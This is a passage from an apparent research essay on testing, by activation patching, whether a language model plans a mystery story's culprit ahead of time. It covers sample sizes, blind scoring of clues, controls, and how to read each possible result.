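where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the power. A slightly more exact formula gives 170.

Stories from the same pair are not independent, however. They share six paragraphs and a donor, so if the patch works once in a pair, it will probably work again. If each pair yields m stories and the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of ρ, the researchers have to multiply by

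1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

With 20 stories per pair and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 · 0.1 = 2.9. Each condition then needs about 490 stories, which takes 25 pairs. The three conditions (the niece patch, the same-culprit patch and no patch) require 1,500 continuations in total. Even sampling 100 stories per pair would only reduce the number of pairs from 25 to 19.

A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. *Where's the Plan?* used five pairs of prompts with 20 lines each. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, patching the last word at the best layer redirected 48 per cent of rhymes, with a 95 per cent interval from 25 to 72. A hundred independent lines would have given an interval of about 38 to 58. The wider interval implies a correlation of roughly 0.25, though five pairs are too few to estimate it well. At 0.25, the factor is 5.75 and the mystery test needs 49 pairs.

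Much smaller experiments can give very unstable results. Akarlar's 33 per cent came from 24 trials on eight prompts, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 18 to 53 per cent. The paper reports 33.3 per cent in one comparison, 29.2 in another and 12.5 in a third for what appears to be the same patch at the same layer and step.

### Scoring the clues blind

If the patch makes the niece guilty more often, the researchers still have to find out whether paragraphs 7 to 11 prepare for that ending. They remove the last paragraph from each story, mix the patched and unpatched stories, and give them to readers who don't know which is which. For each detail in those five paragraphs, the readers decide whether it makes more sense if the doctor is guilty, makes more sense if the niece is guilty, or fits both equally well. Asking who looks suspicious would be a mistake, because mysteries often cast suspicion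 on innocent characters.

The readers must be able to tell the difference in ordinary stories. To check this, the researchers have the model write some stories with the thief named in the prompt and see whether the readers' scores separate stories in which the doctor is the thief from those in which the niece is. The scores may not separate them, judging by a related experiment. Wagner and colleagues removed paragraphs from mysteries written by twelve models and had a language model pick out the missing one from six candidates. Also showing it the text after the reveal improved its score by at most 2.4 paragraphs out of 25 for any model's stories, and lowered it slightly for two models' stories. In many of these stories, the clues evidently depend little on the solution. If readers can't separate the stories when the prompt names the thief, they won't detect a change after patching either.

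The comparison has to include all patched stories, whoever turns out guilty, not just those in which the patch worked. Even without a patch, when an improvising model blames the niece, the story will tend to contain clues against her.

The patch may also change the clues by importing a scene from the donor rather than a planned ending, because the hidden state at a paragraph break carries some information about the next paragraph. If paragraph 7 reveals the niece's debts in both the donor and the patched story, the patch may have transferred only that scene, and the model may have worked out the ending from it later. New clues that fit the recipient's own facts, such as a key mentioned in its second paragraph, would be stronger evidence of a planned ending. The researchers should also count how often the niece appears, in case the patch only makes her more prominent.

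A further run helps separate these routes. The researchers give the unpatched model the first eleven paragraphs of each patched story as plain text and have it write the last paragraph again. If the niece is guilty less often than before, the patched state was still influencing the ending directly. If she is guilty just as often, the words written after the patch are enough to explain the result, and the evidence for a plan depends on what kind of clues those words contain.

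### What each result would mean

| Result | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|
| The text-only predictor does as well as the probe | The ending is partly predictable, but the probe gives no sign that the model has worked out more than the text reveals. Patching could still show whether the model uses what it has. |
| The probe does better, but patching has no effect | The hidden state makes information about the culprit easier to extract than the text does. There is no evidence that the model uses it at this position. |
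| The culprit changes, but the clues do not | The state at the break affects the ending, which is forward planning. If the readers passed their check, there is no sign of backward planning. |
| The culprit and the clues both change | The state affects the ending and the preparation for it. This is evidence of planning in both senses, provided that the patch didn't just import a scene or give the niece more attention. |
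| The prose breaks down | The patch damaged the model, and the result says nothing either way about a plan. |

In the second case, as with the rhymes, the researchers would also need to show that the same method works elsewhere in the same model.

The last case is easy to miss when the damage is mild. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* points out that patching is only informative if the new state changes the model's behaviour without collapsing its performance. Some patched mysteries will read well but name both suspects as the culprit, or nobody, or another character who was never in the house. In Akarlar's experiment, up to a quarter of patched answers were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The researchers should keep stories with these endings in the total and report them separately. If the doctor's share falls from 70 to 45 per cent while the niece's stays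 at 30, the patch has made the doctor a less likely culprit but hasn't switched the culprit to the niece.
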